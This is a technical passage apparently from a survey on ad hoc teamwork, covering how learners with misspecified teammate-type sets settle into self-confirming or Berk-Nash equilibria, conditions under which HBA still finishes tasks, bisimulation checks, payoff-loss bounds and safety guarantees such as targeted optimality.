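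Suppose that in the small game the two types help with these probabilities and the teammate helps half the time. The learner plays Joint whenever it has seen at least three more rounds with help than without, and Safe otherwise. It therefore keeps returning to Joint, which earns an average of only 0.70 per round.

The swings can be very long. In a random walk of this kind, there is about a 40 per cent chance that one type leads for more than 90 per cent of a long game, so a designer who looks at a single game could easily think that the belief has converged.

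Exact ties are unusual. With the 0.9 and 0.2 types, they occur only if the teammate helps with probability 0.580. But near-ties behave similarly for a long time, so the learner in the earlier example needed thousands of rounds to settle when the true rate was 0.6.

### When the learner's actions hide the evidence

A teammate who reacts to the learner can make a false type look exactly right. Suppose the earlier teammate, who helps only after Joint, instead helps with probability 0.9 if the learner played Joint in the previous round and with probability 0.2 otherwise. As long as the learner plays Safe, the teammate behaves exactly like the 0.2 type, and the learner's belief in that type grows. If the learner always played Joint, the teammate would behave like the 0.9 type after the first round, and the learner would earn 1.26 per round.

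The learner begins with Safe and tries Joint only if the 0.2 teammate happens to help often enough early on, for example in the first round. With equal priors, there is a 79 per cent chance that the learner never plays Joint. In that case, its long-run predictions are perfect, and testing them against the teammate's actions would reveal nothing wrong.

Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, which are correct about everything it observes but may be wrong about what would follow from actions it does not take. Esponda and Pouzo stress in their chapter that this can happen even when the true model is among the candidates. In the earlier 20-round game, for instance, the responsive type was in the set, but the learner never tested for it. Albrecht and colleagues cite a related 2004 result by Eddie Dekel and colleagues, who showed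 that when players start with different priors, learning can lead to a self-confirming equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium.

When the true type is missing, the learner's beliefs can be wrong even about the actions it takes all the time. Esponda and Pouzo introduced Berk-Nash equilibrium to describe where play can settle in such cases. For a single learner, let $\sigma(a_i)$ be the share of rounds in which it plays action $a_i$, $Q(\cdot \mid a_i)$ the true distribution of what it observes after that action, and $Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a_i)$ the distribution that type $\theta$ predicts. The shares $\sigma$ are a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that meets two conditions:

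- Every action with a positive share is a best response to the belief.
- The belief gives positive probability only to types that minimise the average divergence

$$\sum_{a_i} \sigma(a_i)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot \mid a_i) \,\|\, Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a_i)\big)$$

The learner's actions determine the weights in this average, so they influence which type fits best, and that type determines the learner's actions. In an equilibrium, the best-fitting type leads the learner to take the same actions that made it fit best. Actions with zero weight drop out of the average, so the evidence doesn't constrain the learner's beliefs about them.

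This feedback can increase an error that all the hypothesised types share. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo's chapter, based on 2018 work by Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack, an agent overestimates its own ability. The agent's output is (ability + effort) × $\theta$ plus noise, where $\theta$ is an unknown outside factor, such as its teammate's productivity.

Suppose the agent's true ability is 1 but it is certain that its ability is 2, the true $\theta$ is 1, and effort $a$ reduces its payoff by $a^2/2$. The best effort is then 1, which yields an average output of 2. The agent expected to produce $3\theta$, so it concludes that $\theta$ is only 0.67. Because the best effort equals $\theta$, it reduces its effort to 0.67. Its output falls to 1.67, which lowers its estimate of $\theta$ to 0.625, so it cuts its effort again. Effort and the estimate both converge to 0.618,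 where the agent's payoff is 1.43 instead of the optimal 1.50. The agent attributes its low output to $\theta$ rather than to its own ability, and each cut in effort makes its estimate of $\theta$ less accurate.

In other games the learner can't settle on one action, because playing any action for long enough leads it to beliefs that favour a different one. Suppose the teammate in the small game does less when the learner does more, helping with probability 0.85 if the learner played Safe in the previous round and 0.5 if the learner played Joint. If the learner keeps playing Safe, it sees the teammate help at a rate of 0.85, comes to believe in the 0.9 type and switches to Joint. If it keeps playing Joint, it sees a rate of 0.5, comes to believe in the 0.2 type and switches back.

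The beliefs favour neither type in the long run only if the overall rate of help is 0.580. For this, the learner must play Joint in a share $\sigma$ of rounds such that $0.85 - 0.35\sigma = 0.580$, so $\sigma = 0.77$. The learner's actions keep changing, but their long-run shares settle at this equilibrium. The learner then earns at most 0.88 per round on average, less than it would by always playing Safe. The best response is to alternate between Safe and Joint, which earns about 1.10 per round, but the learner cannot find this plan because neither hypothesised type reacts to its actions.

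Yaw Nyarko described a similar cycle in 1991. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, a monopolist sells an average of 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10. It believes sales fall along a straight line as the price rises, but none of the lines it considers fits both figures. After many sales at 2, its best-fitting line predicts a revenue of 100 at the higher price, compared with 68 at the lower one, so it raises the price. At 10 it earns only 20, and every line that fits those sales predicts more revenue at 2. In the Berk-Nash equilibrium, it charges 10 in one round out of 36.

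Esponda and Pouzo proved that if play settles, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Their proof adds small random changes to the payoffs and assumes that players care only about the current round. It does not guarantee that play will settle, or that a learner can reach every equilibrium. Their 2026 chapter describes when an equilibrium in a single action is stable. That action must be the only best response under every belief that puts all its weight on the best-fitting types. If so, a learner whose beliefs start close enough to those types will probably converge to it. In the game where the teammate rewards Joint, always playing Safe and always playing Joint both meet this condition, so the first few rounds can determine which one the learner settles on.

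These results assume that the learner faces the same decision in every round. *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) extends the framework to tasks in which actions also change the state, including cases where the agent does not consider the true rule for how the state changes. HBA plans ahead, but this does not necessarily bring the learner closer to an equilibrium. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) found that a forward-looking agent with a wrong model may always see some benefit in another experiment, so its actions may never settle, even in problems where a short-sighted agent's would.

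## When the task still gets finished

A learner whose beliefs settle on a false type, or never settle, may still finish its task. Many ad hoc tasks have a clear end, such as collecting the last piece of food, and a designer may care mainly about whether the team reaches it. *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Albrecht, 2015) distinguishes flexibility, an agent's ability to complete the task with many different teammates, from efficiency, the payoff it earns for the time it takes. HBA completed 83 per cent of foraging tasks with no true type in its set, and this figure measures its flexibility.

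In the paper that contains their convergence theorems, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also asked how the hypothesised types must relate to the true type for HBA to finish the task. Theorems 4 to 7 give four answers, none of which requires the learner's predictions to be right.

### An ideal learner for comparison

The analysis compares two processes in which the learner runs HBA in the same game with the same teammate. In the ideal process $X$, the learner always knows the teammate's current and future types. In the user process $Y$, it uses its hypothesised set and its beliefs. The value $E(H, a_i \mid X)$ is therefore the true expected payoff of action $a_i$ after history $H$, and $E(H, a_i \mid Y)$ is the learner's estimate of it. In each process, the learner picks at random from the actions with the highest value, a set written $\mathbb{A}(H \mid X)$ for the ideal process and $\mathbb{A}(H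 \mid Y)$ for the user process.

The learner earns 1 for reaching a terminal state and nothing otherwise. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), an action's value in $X$ is the probability that the team will eventually finish. With $\gamma < 1$, finishing sooner is worth more, so the learner may choose a faster approach that is less likely to finish the task.

Suppose a quick plan finishes the task at once if the teammate helps and ruins it otherwise, while a slow plan is certain to finish one round later. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a true probability of help of 0.95, the quick plan is worth 0.95 and the slow plan 0.9. $X$ takes the quick plan and fails 5 per cent of the time. A learner that wrongly expects help only half the time takes the slow plan and always finishes. With discounting, then, $X$ does not always finish when $Y$ does, contrary to a remark by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy.

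### How a wrong set can trap the learner

In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's main example, two players each choose L or R in every round, and the task ends as soon as they match. The teammate alternates, starting with L. The table shows the teammate's actions and what three false types predict.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate | L | R | L | R |
| Type "always R" | R | R | R | R |
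| Type "L, R, R repeated" | L | R | R | L |
| Type "R, L repeated" | R | L | R | L |

Suppose first that the set contains "always R" and "L, R, R repeated", and that $\gamma < 1$. Each type predicts only about half of the teammate's actions. But both correctly predict R in round two, so the learner finishes by then whatever it believes.

If the set contains only "R, L repeated", the learner plays the opposite of its teammate in every round and never finishes the task, although it always predicts that it will.

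In this second case, the only type gives probability zero to the teammate's first action, so the product and sum posteriors are both undefined after one round. Suppose the designer fixes this by adding a little noise, so that the type follows its pattern with probability 0.99. The learner's belief in its only type then stays at 1, and the learner fails forever. The designer would have noticed an undefined posterior, but this failure looks like normal operation.

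The failure also depends on discounting. With $\gamma = 1$, the learner values both actions at 1 because it thinks it can always match later. It breaks the tie at random, so it matches with probability one half each round and eventually finishes the task.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call a hypothesised set critical if there is a group of unfinished states $S^c$ that meets three conditions:

1. After every history that ends in $S^c$, some action has a positive expected payoff in both $X$ and $Y$.
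2. $Y$ has a positive probability of entering $S^c$.
3. Once $Y$ is in $S^c$, it never leaves.

The set containing only "R, L repeated" is critical because the learner stays in the unfinished state even though it could leave by switching actions. The first condition excludes dead ends, where no action could finish the task.

A learner that does not discount future rewards can be trapped too. Suppose it has to pass through a doorway, and the task fails for good if both players enter at once. The real teammate always waits for the learner to go first. The learner's only type is a teammate who enters with probability 0.5 in each round until it has gone through, and then stays out of the way. Under this type, going now succeeds with probability 0.5, while waiting for the teammate to pass succeeds with probability 1. The learner therefore waits, and so does the teammate. Ten rounds of the teammate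 waiting have a probability of only 1/1024 under this type, but the learner keeps using it because it has no other.

One practical remedy is to add to the hypothesised types a model that learns the teammate's behaviour during play. If the model is guaranteed to become correct, the set of types will eventually stop being critical.

### Four guarantees

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy state their guarantees in PCTL, a logic for the probabilities of events over time. The expression $F^{<\infty}_{\ge p}\,\mathrm{term}$ means the process reaches a terminal state in finite time with probability at least $p$, and $F^{\le t}_{\ge p}\,\mathrm{term}$ means it does so within $t$ steps. The notation $s^0 \models_X$ means the expression holds in $X$ from the initial state.

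| Theorem | Guarantee | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | If $X$ has some chance of finishing, so does $Y$ | $s^0 \models_X F^{<\infty}_{>0}\,\mathrm{term} \Rightarrow s^0 \models_Y F^{<\infty}_{>0}\,\mathrm{term}$ |
| 5 | If $X$ is certain to finish, so is $Y$ | $s^0 \models_X F^{<\infty}_{\ge 1}\,\mathrm{term} \Rightarrow s^0 \models_Y F^{<\infty}_{\ge 1}\,\mathrm{term}$ |
| 6 | If $X$ finishes with probability at least $p$, so does $Y$ | $s^0 \models_X F^{<\infty}_{\ge p}\,\mathrm{term} \Rightarrow s^0 \models_Y F^{<\infty}_{\ge p}\,\mathrm{term}$ |
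| 7 | $X$ and $Y$ have the same chance of finishing by any deadline $t$ | $s^0 \models_X F^{\le t}_{\ge p}\,\mathrm{term} \Leftrightarrow s^0 \models_Y F^{\le t}_{\ge p}\,\mathrm{term}$ |

Theorems 4 to 6 all require that the set is not critical. Each then adds a condition on what the learner does.

**Theorem 4** requires every action that the learner might choose to have a positive true expected payoff:

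$$E(H, a_i \mid X) > 0 \quad \text{for every history } H \text{ and every } a_i \in \mathbb{A}(H \mid Y)$$

To see why this is enough, suppose that $Y$ could never finish. The states it might visit would then form a set that it never leaves. In each of these states, the learner's chosen action would have a positive true payoff, and its estimated payoff would also be positive unless the learner thought the task was impossible to finish. The set would therefore be critical, which the theorem rules out. Because the condition covers every unfinished history, it cannot hold in a task with dead ends.

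**Theorem 5** concerns the states that the learner's actions lead to. Let $\mu(H, s \mid C)$ be the true probability that process $C$ moves to state $s$ after history $H$:

$$\mu(H, s \mid C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{A}(H \mid C)|} \sum_{a_i \in \mathbb{A}(H \mid C)} \; \sum_{a_j} T(s^t, (a_i, a_j), s)\; \pi(H, a_j, \theta^+)$$

Here $s^t$ is the current state and $\theta^+$ is the true type. The condition is that $Y$ only enters states that $X$ might enter too:

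$$\mu(H, s \mid Y) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu(H, s \mid X) > 0$$

If $X$ is certain to finish, it is also certain to finish from every state it can reach. $Y$ stays within these states, so it could fail only by moving among them forever without finishing, and a set that is not critical prevents this.

The argument works only if the state records everything the teammate's behaviour depends on. Suppose the teammate in the matching task plays L with probability 0.9 until it sees the learner play R, then leaves for good. $X$ plays L and is certain to finish. A learner that expects R plays R, and has only a 10 per cent chance of matching before the teammate leaves. If the state records only that the task is unfinished, the condition holds, because $X$ might also be unfinished after round one. If the state also records whether the teammate has left, the condition correctly fails, because $X$ never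 causes the teammate to leave.

The number of states must also be finite. Suppose the teammate plays R with probability 1/4 in round one, 1/9 in round two, 1/16 in round three and so on, and L otherwise. A learner that always plays R could finish in any round, so it is never trapped. Yet its probability of ever finishing is only one half, while $X$ plays L and is certain to finish. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's model allows such teammates, so Theorem 5 needs a restriction that its statement omits.

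**Theorem 6** requires every action that the learner might choose to be one that $X$ might choose:

$$\mathbb{A}(H \mid Y) \subseteq \mathbb{A}(H \mid X) \quad \text{for every history } H$$

Without discounting, all of $X$'s best actions have the same probability of success, but a learner that chooses freely among them could postpone finishing forever. In the doorway, going and waiting are equally good in $X$, because a learner that waits can go later. The trapped learner therefore always takes an action that $X$ might take, and fails only because its set is critical.

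With discounting, actions of equal value can have different chances of success. If the teammate helps with probability 0.9 in the earlier choice between plans, the quick and slow plans are both worth 0.9. $X$ tosses a coin between them and finishes 95 per cent of the time. $Y$ might choose them in any proportion, so its probability of finishing can be anywhere from 90 to 100 per cent. Theorem 6 guarantees only that the success rates of both processes lie between the lowest and highest possible with $X$'s best actions.

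The conditions of Theorems 5 and 6 are sufficient but not necessary. They fail in the matching task with the harmless set, because $X$ has always finished after round one but the learner may not have. The learner still always finishes eventually.

### Matching transitions instead of predictions

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy regard the guarantee in Theorem 7 as the right definition of an optimal set of types, because it covers speed as well as success. Its condition is a probabilistic bisimulation between $X$ and $Y$, a concept that Kim Larsen and Arne Skou introduced in 1991. It is a way of sorting the states of both processes into classes so that:

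- the initial state of $X$ and the initial state of $Y$ are in the same class;
- no class contains both finished and unfinished states;
- any two states in the same class, one from each process, have the same probability of moving into each class $\hat{S}$, that is, $\mu(H_X, \hat{S} \mid X) = \mu(H_Y, \hat{S} \mid Y)$, where $H_X$ and $H_Y$ are histories that end in those states.

The proof uses a single graph with one node for each class and one arrow for each possible move between classes. Both processes start at the same node and follow the same arrows with the same probabilities. The probability of having finished after $t$ steps is a sum over paths of length $t$, so it is the same for both. The proof needs no separate condition about critical sets, because a trap that affected only $Y$ would give the two processes different transitions.

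Suppose a teammate in the matching task plays L with a fixed probability, and the learner's only hypothesised type plays L with probability 0.9. With $\gamma < 1$, the learner always plays L. The table compares the learner with $X$, which plays whichever action the teammate plays more often.

| Teammate's chance of L | Average rounds, $X$ | Average rounds, $Y$ | $Y$ certain to finish? | Bisimulation? |
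|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.50 | yes | no |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10.00 | yes | no |
| 0 | 1.00 | never finishes | no | no |

With the 0.6 teammate, the learner's prediction is wrong by 0.3 in every round, but it plays as well as if it knew the truth. Its actions, or less strictly the transitions that follow from them, have to match what they would be if it knew the truth. Under a bisimulation, even the actions may differ. For example, if two routes around a table take equally long, $X$ may go left while $Y$ goes right.

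The table also shows that the learner can be slow to finish even when a set is not critical. With the teammate who plays L a tenth of the time, the learner is certain to finish but takes nine times as long as $X$. If the teammate played L once in a thousand rounds, the set would still not be critical, and the learner would need a thousand rounds on average. Where time matters, a designer should look at the probability of finishing by a deadline, as in Theorem 7.

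### Running the check

Albrecht and colleagues point out that model checkers, programs that verify properties of systems with many states, can test for a bisimulation automatically. A designer would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour for the teammate to stand in for the true type.
2. Write $X$ and $Y$ as Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The states must record whatever the teammate remembers and, for $Y$, the learner's beliefs.
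3. Put the states of both chains into two blocks, finished and unfinished.
4. Pick a block and compute each state's probability of moving into it. If the states within any block have different probabilities, split that block accordingly.
5. Repeat step 4 until no block needs splitting. The two processes are bisimilar if their initial states are still in the same block.

With the 0.6 teammate, the unfinished states of $X$ and $Y$ both move to the finished block with probability 0.6, so the procedure stops at once and leaves them in the same block. With the 0.4 teammate, the probabilities are 0.6 for $X$ and 0.4 for $Y$, so the first pass separates them.

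This procedure, called partition refinement, is fast for a given model. According to *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023), its running time is proportional to the model's size times a logarithmic factor. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) reports that PRISM, a widely used open-source model checker, includes a version of it.

The size of the model is more likely to be the obstacle. If the learner considers two types with fixed action probabilities and the teammate has two actions, the learner's beliefs depend only on how often the teammate has taken each action. Over ten rounds, there are at most 66 combinations of these counts. If the teammate can react to the whole history, two players with five actions each can produce about 95 trillion different sequences of ten joint actions. A designer would then have to shorten the teammate's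 memory or the deadline.

Bisimulation also requires probabilities to be exactly equal. If $X$ matches with probability 0.60 in each round and $Y$ with 0.59, they are not bisimilar, although their chances of finishing within three rounds are 93.6 and 93.1 per cent. A designer who can tolerate such a gap is better off computing the two chances of finishing directly. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* introduces a variant meant to be less sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, but its running time can grow with the sixth power of the number of states, which for a thousand states means up to $10^{18}$ operations, ignoring constant factors.

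A weaker relation, probabilistic simulation, would be enough to ensure that $Y$ does at least as well as $X$ by every deadline. Albrecht and colleagues note that there are fewer algorithms for checking it and that they need much more computation.

### The need for a supposed teammate

Every condition in Theorems 4 to 7 refers to the true type, through either the payoffs in $X$ or the transition probabilities. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is done before any interaction and relies on the true types. A designer who does not know the teammate can therefore run the check only against possible teammates. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that such a check would be valid, but they do not report trying it on a set of types.

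Checking a teammate can be worthwhile even when the designer could add that teammate to the set, because one check can cover a whole range of teammates. In the matching task, a learner with the 0.9 type always plays L. As in the earlier A-or-B game, this is a best response to every teammate who favours L. The check can also show which teammates would trap the learner, in this case only one who never plays L.

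Records of play with the actual teammates can also provide a guarantee. The algorithm in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) takes such records, a few candidate policies for the learner and a list of possible teammate types. It estimates how well each candidate would have done and computes a lower bound on its true performance at a chosen level of confidence. It returns the best candidate whose bound is above a required minimum, or none if they all fall short.

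The types only reduce noise in the estimates. Even if every listed type is false, the estimates remain correct on average because the algorithm uses the recorded learner's known policy to correct for how it differs from the candidate policy. In Zorzi and colleagues' experiments, however, the true types were always on the list, so the results do not show how much more data the algorithm would need without them. In foraging, it never returned a policy below the required minimum, but even with 10,000 recorded episodes and the less strict of two bounds, it found an acceptable policy only about 75 per cent of the time.

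This guarantee holds only if the teammates behave in future as they did in the records, and if their action probabilities in each state do not depend on which policy the learner follows. It therefore suits a robot that joins the same warehouse team every day better than one that works with strangers.

Theorems 4 to 7 also cover only the payoff for finishing. Under Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's definition, two routes that take the same time are interchangeable, even if one uses twice as much energy. The small game with Safe and Joint has no terminal state, so a false type can affect only how much the learner earns.

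## How much payoff a missing type can cost

In the small game with Safe and Joint, the learner's loss from a false type can range from nothing to a large share of its payoff. In general, the loss is small if the learner's predictions are nearly right after every possible history, but it can be very large if one wrong action permanently changes the teammates' behaviour.

### A bound for near misses

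The total variation distance between two predictions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of actions. With two actions, it is the difference in the probability of one of them. The type that helps with probability 0.9 is therefore 0.1 away from a teammate who helps with probability 0.8.

Suppose that the learner's prediction is within a distance $d$ of the truth after every history, that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 per round, and that the game lasts $H$ rounds. Imagine two copies of the game, one with the real teammate and one with the predicted teammate, in which the learner follows the same policy $\rho$. With suitably paired random draws, the two teammates choose different actions with probability at most $d$ in each round. The probability that the copies have diverged by round $t$ is then at most $td$. Payoffs are identical until the copies diverge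 and differ by at most 1 per round afterwards, so

$$|V_{\text{true}}(\rho) - V_{\text{pred}}(\rho)| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} td \;=\; \frac{dH(H+1)}{2}$$

Call this limit $B$. The learner picks the policy $\hat\rho$ that looks best under its predictions, while $\rho^*$ is the true best response. The learner may underestimate $\rho^*$ by up to $B$ and overestimate $\hat\rho$ by up to $B$:

$$V_{\text{true}}(\rho^*) \le V_{\text{pred}}(\rho^*) + B \le V_{\text{pred}}(\hat\rho) + B \le V_{\text{true}}(\hat\rho) + 2B$$

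The learner therefore loses at most $dH(H+1)$. With ten rounds and $d = 0.02$, that is 2.2 out of a possible 10.

A learner can come close to losing this much. Suppose it must commit to one of two projects for ten rounds, and each project yields 1 per round until the teammate abandons it for good. The learner thinks the teammate abandons either project with probability 0.02 per round, so it expects about 8.96 from each. In fact the probability is 0.04 for the first project and zero for the second. If a tiny bonus leads the learner to choose the first, it gets 8.04 on average instead of the 10 it would get from the second, a loss of 1.96.

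The loss grows with the square of the game's length because one unexpected action can affect every later round. In the small game, if the teammate ignores the learner's actions, an error affects only the current round and reduces the payoff by at most $1.4d$. The learner that relied on the 0.9 type with a 0.6 teammate lost 0.16 per round, below the limit of 0.42.

For most missing types, $d$ is too large for the bound to be useful. The bound exceeds the total possible payoff once $d$ is above $1/(H+1)$, which is about 0.09 for ten rounds and 0.01 for a hundred. When a learner has settled on the 0.9 type but its teammate is a 0.8 type, $d$ is already above the ten-round limit, even though the learner loses nothing by playing Joint.

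The condition must also hold after every history, so a prediction that is right on average is not enough. If the teammate helps only in odd rounds, the 0.2 type is off by 0.8 in every odd round. If the type and the teammate are both deterministic, the distance is 1 even if the type predicts the wrong action after only one history.

The learner may never encounter some of these histories. If the teammate helps only after Joint, a learner that uses the 0.2 type is wrong by 0.8 after Joint and by 0.2 after Safe. If the learner always plays Safe, it observes only the smaller error. A designer therefore can't estimate $d$ from the learner's own games alone.

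Even a complete set of types fails the condition at first. With equal priors, the learner's first prediction is 0.55, which is 0.35 from the true value if the teammate is the 0.9 type. The bound becomes useful only after the learner's beliefs have settled.

### When the true type has a close neighbour

*Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2020) proves a related guarantee for types described by a short vector of numbers, $\theta$. Its AdaptPool algorithm computes a best response to each type on a training list. During play, it estimates $\theta$ from the teammate's actions and uses the response stored for the nearest listed type. A second algorithm, AdaptDQN, replaces the stored responses with one neural network that takes the estimate as an input.

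The guarantee rests on three quantities:

- $\alpha$ limits how fast the learner's payoffs change with $\theta$. For types $\theta$ and $\theta'$, the payoffs differ by at most $\alpha\, r_{\max} \lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest payoff per step.
- $\beta$ limits how fast the teammate's behaviour changes. In every state, the KL divergence between the two types' action probabilities is at most $\beta \lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$.
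- $I$ measures the teammate's influence, from 0 if its actions have no effect on the next state to 1 if they have the greatest possible effect.

Let $J_\theta(\pi)$ be the learner's total discounted payoff from policy $\pi$ with a teammate of type $\theta$, and let $\pi^*_\theta$ be the best response to that type. If the learner uses the response to a type $\hat\theta$ at a distance of at most $\epsilon$ from the true type $\theta$, then

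$$J_\theta(\pi^*_{\hat\theta}) \;\ge\; J_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{I\sqrt{2\beta\epsilon}\;r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The first deduction accounts for errors about payoffs, and the second for errors about what the teammate will do. Because $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the length of the game, the second deduction again grows with the square of the length.

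Neither deduction requires the true type to be on the list. If every possible type is within $\epsilon'$ of a listed one and the estimate is within $\epsilon''$ of the truth, the guarantee holds with $\epsilon = \epsilon' + \epsilon''$. In the small game, 25 evenly spaced types put every fixed probability of help within 0.02 of a listed one. But if the teammate's probability of helping can depend on what both players did in the previous round, a type consists of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four combinations of actions. The same spacing requires $25^5$ types, or nearly ten million.

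Ghosh and colleagues tested both algorithms on a five-by-five grid where two players collect two kinds of fruit. The vector $\theta$ gave the value of each kind of fruit, between −1 and 1, and the learner inferred these values from the teammate's movements. Across 441 test types, both algorithms had a much smaller worst-case loss than learners with a fixed policy. AdaptPool did better when the types in its list were spaced 0.25 apart than when they were spaced 1 apart.

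The theorem explains little of this success, because the experiment used $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ equal to 10,000. For example, if $I$, $\beta$ and $r_{\max}$ are all 1, the theorem allows a loss of about 7,070 at a distance of 0.25, even though the total payoff cannot exceed 100. The test also favoured the method, because every test type belonged to the same two-parameter family as the training types and the teammate ignored the learner when choosing its moves.

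### Mistakes the learner cannot undo

*Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams* (Agmon, Barrett and Stone, 2014) shows how much a learner can lose by misidentifying a teammate. The learner tries to lead a team to its best joint action in a repeated game with shared payoffs. Some teammates are best responders, which choose whatever would be best for the team if everyone else repeated their last action. One teammate, B, may be either a best responder or a second agent that can lead.

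In their example with four agents, the learner and B have two actions each, and two best responders, C and D, have five each. The team gets the highest payoff, 20, if the learner and B both keep their first action or both switch to their second. The learner's best choice depends on B's type. If the learner misjudges B's type, one of them may switch while the other doesn't.

Agmon and colleagues show what happens if only B switches. C and D move to a pair of actions worth 1. Each could then raise the team's payoff to 10 by changing its action alone, but both change at once and reach a pair worth 6. Again, each could reach 10 by changing back alone, but both change back and return to the pair worth 1. The team earns an average of 3.5 instead of 20, and nothing the learner or B does later can stop the cycle.

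The loss can be a larger share of the payoff than in this example. In any game with such a trap and payoffs between 0 and 1, we can set the payoffs in the best reachable cycle to 1 and shrink all the others to between 0 and a tiny number $\varepsilon$. A learner that falls into the trap then loses at least $1 - \varepsilon$ per round, almost everything it could have earned, and its total loss grows for as long as the game lasts.

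Agmon and colleagues generated 10 million random games with four agents and three actions, and tested four possible types for the uncertain teammate. Even the most harmful mistake about its type kept the team from its best cycle in only 73,932 games, or 0.7 per cent. The researchers warn that real tasks may differ, since agents in a random game can usually lead their teammates to almost any joint action. A team of two can always still reach its best outcome with these teammates.

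The REACT algorithm looks for points of no return, where the choice of action determines which cycles remain reachable. It weighs each choice by the learner's belief in each type. If the learner in the four-agent example believes with probability 0.8 that B can lead, keeping its first action is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 16.7, and switching is worth only 6.8. REACT reduced the number of failures considerably, but it considers only the listed types, so it may not detect a point of no return if the true type is missing.

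### What the maximin value protects

In the small game, the learner can guarantee a payoff of 1 per round whatever the teammate does, which is the maximin value. The table compares the long-run average payoff per round of Safe and the alternatives.

| Teammate | Always Safe | Always Joint | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never helps | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Helps 20% of the time | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
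| Helps only in odd rounds | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Helps 80% of the time | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Helps 90% of the time | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Helps only after Joint | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

A learner that always plays Safe avoids a loss of 0.72 per round with the 0.2 teammate but gives up 0.26 per round with the 0.9 teammate, or 26 over a hundred rounds. It gives up the most with a teammate who makes Joint worthwhile, because Safe rules out successful cooperation as well as failed cooperation.

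Many cooperative tasks have no useful safe option. In the A-or-B matching game, the learner can guarantee at most 0.5, by tossing a coin, which is half of what a coordinated pair gets. In a foraging task where every item takes two players to lift, a teammate who refuses to help reduces the payoff to zero. The maximin value is therefore zero, and guaranteeing it doesn't help the learner.

### Near-best payoffs for a chosen class of teammates

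Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, combine the maximin value with a stronger promise for some teammates. The designer chooses a target class of behaviours. For any tolerance $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the learner must meet the following standards with probability at least $1 - \delta$ once the game is long enough:

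- **Targeted optimality:** with any teammate in the class, its average payoff is within $\epsilon$ of what the best response would earn.
- **Safety:** with any other teammate, its average payoff is at least the maximin value minus $\epsilon$.

Another standard covers games between copies of the learner. The required length may grow only polynomially with $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the game.

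Powers and Shoham's algorithm targets teammates who choose their actions with fixed probabilities. It explores first, then plays a best response if the teammate's behaviour looks stable, and uses the maximin strategy when its average payoff falls too low. Unlike HBA with two types, it can learn any fixed probability of help, including 0.6 or 0.8. But the teammate who helps only in odd rounds does not act with fixed probabilities, so the algorithm guarantees only close to 1 per round, while the best response would earn 1.2.

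*Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) extends the class to teammates whose behaviour depends on at most the last $K_{\max}$ rounds. The extended class includes every teammate in the table. The one who helps only in odd rounds, for instance, does the opposite of what it did in the previous round. The learner builds a separate model of the teammate for each memory length from 0 to $K_{\max}$. It then picks the shortest memory length beyond which extra rounds don't noticeably improve prediction, and uses that model to learn a response.

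The designer gives the learner only $K_{\max}$ instead of a list of types, but the learner needs much more experience because it has to observe what the teammate does after each possible sequence of the relevant length. In the small game there are four such sequences for a memory of one round and about a million for ten. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma with teammates who remembered five rounds, Chakraborty and Stone's learner took about 16,000 rounds to play nearly optimally. That may be acceptable when the teammate is also a program, but few people would play that long.

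The class also excludes unforgiving teammates, such as a prisoner's dilemma player who answers a single defection by defecting forever. The learner can discover this rule only by defecting, after which it can never regain cooperation.

Chakraborty and Stone later found a flaw in their safety guarantee. If the teammate was outside the class, their learner could settle on its best-fitting model and then earn less than the maximin value. The corrected algorithm periodically compares its average payoff with that value and, if the average is too far below it, plays the maximin strategy for a while. In the small game, that strategy is Safe, which earns exactly 1 per round, so playing it moves the average closer to 1 but cannot make up an earlier loss. A learner that averaged 0.84 over 100 rounds needs another 220 rounds of Safe to raise its average to 0.95.

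### Regret when the teammate reacts

Many learning algorithms come with a guarantee that their regret grows slowly. External regret, the usual measure, compares the learner's payoff with that of the best single action, assuming the teammate would have acted as it did:

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u(a, b^t) - u(a^t, b^t) \,\big]$$

Here $a^t$ and $b^t$ are the learner's and the teammate's actions in round $t$. The comparison is fair if the teammate ignores the learner. But if the teammate reacts, it uses a payoff that the learner could not have earned, because different actions would have led to different reactions. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that an algorithm can even achieve low regret by provoking reactions that make every alternative look bad.

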